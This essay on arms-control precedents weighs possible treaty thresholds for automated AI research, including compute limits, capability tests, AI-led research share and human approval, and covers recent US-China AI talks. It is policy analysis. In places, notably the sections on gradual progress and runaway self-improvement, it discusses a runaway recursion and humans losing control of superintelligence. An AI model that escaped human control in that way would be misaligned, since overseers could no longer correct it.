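Governments argued about measurement, scope (which objects a rule covers) and meaning (what its words forbid). They rarely settled disputes about measurement by talking. The joint experiment of 1988 eased the dispute over Soviet test yields, but the dispute over the 9M729 missile had no such experiment and remained unresolved. Work done in advance helps, as Daley's example of the Group of Scientific Experts shows. Its members spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system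 for the 1996 test ban.

Members were best able to agree on scope where a treaty had a standing body. The chemical convention has a staff to assess proposals and a conference that can vote, and its members agreed to cover the Novichok agents. The missile regime has neither, and its members never agreed on how to treat drones. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a standing body, because no industry wanted to sell Novichoks.

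Disputes over meaning lasted longest. The ABM Treaty's commission never fully settled what "in an ABM mode" meant. A 2021 vote under the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the majority a common reading of how the treaty applies to aerosols of drugs such as fentanyl, but Russia opposed it. The IAEA wrote in its 2001 glossary that the text was not meant for adjudicating problems of definition. A forum can narrow the meaning of a term when its members want the same thing from the term, but otherwise it mostly records their disagreement.

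### Agreements without oversight, and limits that never existed

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, counted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. The rest have independent verification, reporting by the parties, or consultation. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, the 2000s none, and the 2010s two, one of which, New START, expired in February 2026.

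The count comes from a two-day research event, and some of its labels are loose. One heading describes 40% of agreements as 40% of "regulated weapons". The post also places the SALT agreements in its era of independent inspection, although the superpowers checked SALT I with their own satellites. More importantly, an agreement without oversight provisions may still be easy to check, as the naval treaties were. The 40% therefore includes both limits that nobody could verify and limits that needed no inspectors.

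Wan and colleagues think verified agreements require mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues nearly the opposite, that doubt about a rival, especially during political upheaval at home, makes intrusive agreements more likely. States that trust each other don't need inspectors, and states certain that a rival will cheat won't sign. The INF Treaty fits her account better. In 1987 American officials wanted strict inspections because they were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

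She counts about 225 agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The table includes only limits that governments managed to create, so it overstates how often a workable proxy exists. American and Soviet negotiators, for example, tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Moscow wanted to ban the Space Shuttle because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and Washington could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

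The limits on computers and chips were rules that sellers imposed on buyers. They show how a performance threshold works in a fast-moving market, but no two rivals have yet used such a limit to restrain themselves. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, partly because rivals gain little by limiting them together.

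## Possible thresholds for automated AI research, tested against the cases

A treaty line on automated AI research would have to get two rivals to restrain themselves based on a measure of a fast-moving commercial technology, which no computer limit has yet done. Governments would first have to choose the measure. The older cases suggest asking how closely each candidate tracks automated AI research, whether a rival state could observe it, how quickly it would become outdated, and which earlier limit it resembles.

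*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including test results, staff surveys, the number of human researchers, the division of computing power, and the share of the research budget spent on capital. The group, mostly from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. At the most automated end of their scale, teams of AI systems carry out every stage. The group concludes that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so they want companies to use several together. They wrote for companies and their own governments, and many of the metrics come from records that only the laboratory holds.

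| Measure | Closeness to the concept | What a rival could observe | How it ages | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distant; limits an earlier step | Chips and data centres, with inspectors | A fixed limit loosens about threefold a year | Significant quantity; computer limits |
| Capability tests | Close to ability, not to use | Nothing without access to the model | Models outgrow the tests | Missile range as tested |
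| Share of research that AI leads | Closest | Only the company's own figures | The meaning of "lead" shifts | Breakout time |
| Agents and research computing power | Fairly close | Data centres, but not their use | As fast as chips and models improve | Centrifuge limits in the 2015 Iran deal |
| Human approval | Close to the scientists' red line | Records that the laboratory keeps | The words last, but the review gets thinner | Permitted purposes for chemicals |

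### Training compute

The most detailed draft treaty limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones. The ban is set below the training compute of models that already exist, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

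Compute is an indirect proxy for automated research, since a smaller training run may produce a better researcher than a larger one. Like the IAEA's count of plutonium, a compute threshold applies to an earlier step that outsiders have some chance of seeing. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the draft would forbid groups of more than 16 H100-class chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored facilities. At half its peak speed, a group of 16 performs roughly 8 × 10^15 operations per second, so it would reach the monitoring line in about two weeks and the ban in about four years.

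A fixed compute limit would soon become too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would match what 10^24 achieves today, and 16 hidden chips could finish it in two weeks. The computer limits of the 1990s became too strict over time, so officials could raise them and please the industry. They would have to lower a compute limit, and nobody has managed to lower the significant quantity in half a century. More capable models also don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, in which case a limit set between the two would have stopped only the weaker model.

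### Results on capability tests

A test of whether a model can do research comes closer to the concept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A treaty would have to fix that rate, because the same model has a much longer horizon at 50% than at 80%. When Chan and colleagues wrote, the best model's 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes. Most existing tests cover software engineering and barely measure a model's ability to choose what to study. A model that scores well may also add little to a laboratory's output if staff struggle to fit it into their work.

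Radar can track a missile test from abroad, but testing a model inside a building leaves no signal outside. Inspectors would need access to the model and proof that it was the strongest version. Its owner could withhold the tools that make it effective, much as Russia could have flown the 9M729 with a half-empty tank. MIRI adds that developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after its main training, in ways they cannot fully foresee. A test result today therefore gives limited assurance about the same model in six months.

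The tests become outdated even faster than the models. In May 2026 METR said that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. If a treaty had set its line at 40 hours, a working week, inspectors would have had no reliable test for it. The parties to the 150-kiloton limit argued for years over how to interpret seismometer readings, but no explosion was too large for the seismometers to measure.

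### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The 26% is for August and describes work under human supervision. This index comes closest to measuring automated AI research, because full automation would put it near 100%. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the result depends on how the raters divide it up. If AI led 90 routine projects in a laboratory while people led the ten that set its direction, AI's share would be 90% by number of projects. If those ten projects used half of the computing power, its share by computing power would be 50%.

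A rival could not observe any of this. It would have to accept the company's figure or read records that reveal what the company is working on. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. That suits a government supervising its own companies, but a rival would learn little from a total the other side had compiled. A company that now reports a rising share with some pride would also have a reason to understate it if 50% triggered a ban.

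The index resembles breakout time, a useful estimate that depends on disputed assumptions. In the 2015 Iran deal, breakout time was used to set limits on things that inspectors could count, and the share of research done by AI could be used in the same way. But the meaning of that share would change over time. Chan and colleagues expect people to move towards checking experiments as AI takes over running them, so the share might stop well short of 100% even as people did less and less of the work they originally did.

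### The number of agents and their computing power

Hendrycks's example of "thousands of AIs" suggests counting agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A developer could easily manipulate that count by running 10,000 agents at ten times human pace instead of 100,000 at human pace on the same chips. The computing power assigned to research is a better unit because it would be the same in both cases. Chan and colleagues think outside researchers could already begin to use public sources to estimate how companies divide their computing power.

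Large data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they give off too much heat to put underground easily. But a rival cannot tell from outside whether the chips are running research agents or answering customers' questions. Both are *inference* (running a finished model), and the draft treaty's compute limits apply to training. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

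The closest precedent for a limit on the chips used for AI research is the limit on Iran's centrifuges, which inspectors could count but Iran could reconnect. An AI company could move its chips from serving customers to research much faster than Iran could rebuild a cascade, perhaps within a day. A chip limit would also need a measure of chip performance, which would become outdated as the computer formulas did, and more efficient models would get more research out of each permitted chip.

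### A rule requiring human approval

The scientists' rule at Beijing depends on human approval, and Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight suggests what approval might mean. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, so a signature from someone who cannot follow the work would not count. Their metrics include how researchers spend their time, which actions a laboratory permits its AI systems to take, how much it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, and how many errors turn up after review.

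Such a rule has no number to go out of date, but the review it requires can become cursory. If 50 reviewers work eight-hour days and AI agents submit 1,000 changes a day to the laboratory's code, each change gets 24 minutes of review. At 10,000 changes a day, each gets 2.4 minutes, although the laboratory still has a signature for every one.

A rival could see only the records the laboratory chose to keep. The nearest precedent is the list of permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which proved hard to apply to tear gas. Record-keeping would still have some value, because a training run without an approval record could give inspectors a specific violation to pursue, as an undeclared chemical plant does.

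### Gradual progress and a short last step

MIRI's main objection to the red line on fully automated research is that no laboratory would cross it on any particular day. MIRI expects the speed-up that AI gives researchers to rise smoothly, so a state could hand a little more of the work to AI each month without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. Strategists call this *salami slicing*, and MIRI compares it with the disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan.

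It also argues that the line lies too close to the danger. A laboratory may switch its AI agents from writing ordinary software to designing their successors within a week. If the resulting system soon produced a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, a rival would need to notice the change and respond almost at once. Moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible helps less than it seems to, because a model that improves at programming will probably improve at AI research too. MIRI also considers the plan circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to secure inspections, but a state cannot make a precise threat about something it cannot yet monitor.

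Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If it proved faster, states could use the inspections that deterrence had produced by then to enforce earlier lines with wider margins. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has wanted to test how destructive the attack would have to be. Where talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to show a government that it has gone too far. They answer the charge of circularity by saying that deterrence can begin with espionage and each state's own means of disruption, then grow into shared verification.

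The reply on timing and the fear of a recursion lasting days or weeks both rest on projections. Even months may not be enough time to act. Heinonen estimated that concealed enrichment in Iran would have left governments only three or four months out of a year to act, even with inspectors in the country. The cyberattack example is also a poor match for salami slicing, because everyone notices a blackout. Gradual pressure is the better answer, because a rival could respond to small steps with small penalties, though it would still need to know roughly how far the other side had gone.

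MIRI prefers a line at chip factories or at the concentration of chips in data centres, and its researchers later developed this idea into detailed limits in a draft treaty. Outsiders can see factories and data centres much earlier, but the whole AI industry uses them, so this line would restrict a great deal of harmless work. MIRI accepts that such a line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

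### Does "fully automated" behave like a zero limit?

A treaty that banned only AI research with "no human contribution" would set nearly the loosest limit possible, because a state could automate 99% of the work and still comply by keeping a few people involved. The zero limit in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, is the strictest possible, because even the smallest nuclear explosion is a breach.

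The true counterpart to a zero-yield test ban would be a ban on any AI contribution to AI research, but laboratories have been using AI in their research for some time. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates half of Google's new code. Any workable line would therefore have to fall somewhere between no AI contribution and full automation, and negotiators would have to argue about where. Zero appealed to the test-ban negotiators because it spared them that kind of argument about the size of explosions.

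Nuclear physics suggests a more natural boundary, between a subcritical chain reaction, which dies out, and a supercritical one, which grows. Research by AI could behave similarly, depending on how large each round of improvement is relative to the one before. If each round were half as large as the last, all the rounds together would add up to only twice the first. If each were 20% larger, ten rounds would add up to about 26 times the first, and the growth would continue. A shortage of computing power or the friction of real work might hold this ratio below one, as Chan and colleagues note, and the evidence for a runaway loop is so far limited. A treaty at this boundary would limit the runaway growth that people fear, but there is no agreed way to measure the ratio, even inside a laboratory.

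### A ban by purpose with a list that can change

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests combining a general ban with specific lists. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has roughly this form. Its first article forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", or to attempt it, and the other articles limit training, chips and research. The researchers call their numbers guesses and expect many such details to be kept outside the main text, as inspection details are under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

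For automated research, the general rule might forbid states to let AI systems develop stronger AI systems without meaningful human control. For the list, the draft usefully proposes that inspectors check whether developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, and treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. The chemical schedules cover only listed suspicious substances, so they did not include the agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny. A list of approved methods would avoid that gap because a new method would be off limits until the parties accepted it, but harmless new methods would have to wait for approval too.

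The "types and quantities" test also has a possible equivalent for AI. Inspectors can compare a company's phosgene with the foam it makes, and could compare an AI company's chips with the customers it serves. If a company claimed that 100,000 chips were serving customers, but customer requests would keep only 30,000 busy, it would have to explain the other 70,000. Total customer traffic reveals less than research records do, but a company could inflate it with artificial requests.

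Checking people would be harder than checking chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so interviews and whistleblowers could help expose a secret project. That method becomes less effective as automation advances, because laboratories need fewer researchers and there are fewer people to interview. Industry would also resist additions to the list, because leading AI companies want to automate their research, whereas no company wanted to sell Novichoks. In that respect, the list would resemble the missile regime's rule on drones, which its members never agreed to change.

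### Where the comparison with older weapons breaks down

AI belongs with biotechnology and cyber weapons in the hardest category of Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, where no agreement has included inspections. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium in a power station, but the same AI system may both write a shopping website and improve its successor.

Governments ran their own nuclear programmes, but private companies do most AI research, and MIRI thinks governments may let them press ahead for fear that any intervention would help a rival. A treaty is still possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, which pass laws that oblige private firms to declare their plants and admit inspectors. The main difference is that AI companies have more reason to lobby against a treaty, since an AI company would lose far more from a strict limit than a chemical company loses by declaring its plants.

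A deeper problem is that no established science connects any of these measures to a catastrophe. The IAEA can argue about 8 kg or 4 kg of plutonium because scientists know how a bomb works. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead in AI, given that the United States and China seem only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Missile negotiators also worked with uncertain forecasts when they chose 500 kg, but they were guessing the weight of a weapon that already existed.

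States can also tolerate some failure in nuclear control. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty still limited its spread. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one failure, and so would need much better verification than any earlier treaty achieved. They therefore treat precedents as evidence that governments can adopt such mechanisms, not that the mechanisms would work here.

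Hendrycks and Khoja similarly concede that their scheme differs from nuclear deterrence, because states would threaten sabotage before a project succeeds rather than retaliation after an attack. They therefore compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes of 2025, and a government that sabotaged a rival's data centres might likewise know less afterwards about what remained. Hendrycks and Khoja need the scheme to hold only for some years, until states can agree on something more verifiable.

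Shared interest in restraint may be the weakest point. The ABM Treaty ended when one party came to want what it banned, and MIRI doubts that either Washington or Beijing would settle for second place in AI. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop. But a system that nobody controls would threaten its makers as well as their rivals, so restraint need not depend on trust or goodwill. Some of the people building these systems worry about losing control. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump was more optimistic that month, calling the technology "almost completely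 good" but adding that it needed watching.

### Changing the line and leaving the agreement

Scher and colleagues want the parties to be able to change the compute limits during negotiations and after the agreement takes effect. They would leave decisions to an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China, because a small group can act quickly. The missile regime, which needs the consent of 35 members, shows the danger of giving decisions to a large group. But other countries would have to obey limits they had no vote on, and the draft relies on nearly all of them joining.

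Speed matters more here than in the chemical case. Adding Novichok agents to the schedules took about 20 months from the first formal proposal. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall roughly sixfold in that time. The agreement could lower the limit automatically each year unless the council voted otherwise, so anyone who wanted a looser rule would have to persuade the council. A fixed schedule would still fail to account for sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself. They want to restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason.

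The draft sets conditions for ending the restrictions, not a date. The parties might lift them once researchers had years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls against misuse. A globally monitored project would then develop the technology cautiously. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They also say leaders might have to weigh the danger of a rival's suspected secret project against the risks of abandoning the agreement.

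A withdrawal clause like the ABM Treaty's, which required six months' notice, would give little protection in such a crisis. The draft lets existing chips keep running under supervision, and acknowledges that a state might break out quickly as a result. Destroying the chips and their supply chain could lengthen the time needed to break out to a decade or more, but at a far higher cost. A cheaper safeguard would require a departing state to keep inspectors in its data centres until the notice expired. Other governments would learn before then whether it had begun the forbidden work, although a state determined to break the agreement could expel the inspectors too.

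Scher and colleagues propose to reach the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The talks between Washington and Beijing have not yet reached even the first stage.

### What the United States and China have defined

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House named the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as a name for the technology. China's foreign ministry called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. If a treaty used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, the term would no longer distinguish the far stronger systems that Hendrycks or the MIRI researchers want to prevent.

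Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". By mid-November the two governments had still not announced what would be serious enough to report, who would staff the channel or how the other side should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert threshold would commit the governments to much less than a treaty line, because crossing it would lead only to a message.

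Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Both subjects are relevant to a treaty line on automated research, since capability tests and human approval are among the candidate measures. The agenda he described did not include automated research.

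Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on guardrails, but it is a brief summary from a news aggregator, so the agreement needs confirmation. It also reports that Trump said they discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

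The next day Bessent announced a more concrete understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains it. The governments have not settled which operations are "major" or how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would check, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The Czech outlet Volný asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. A rule on human approval of AI research would likewise have to settle whether one approval could cover many experiments or each would need its own. In 2024, President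 Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower rule, that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. That rule is easier to interpret because it concerns one rare and unmistakable decision.

The US government has also limited where the talks may lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen. Three days before that summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, a move Beijing opposed. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Trump and Xi were due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting that year, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.
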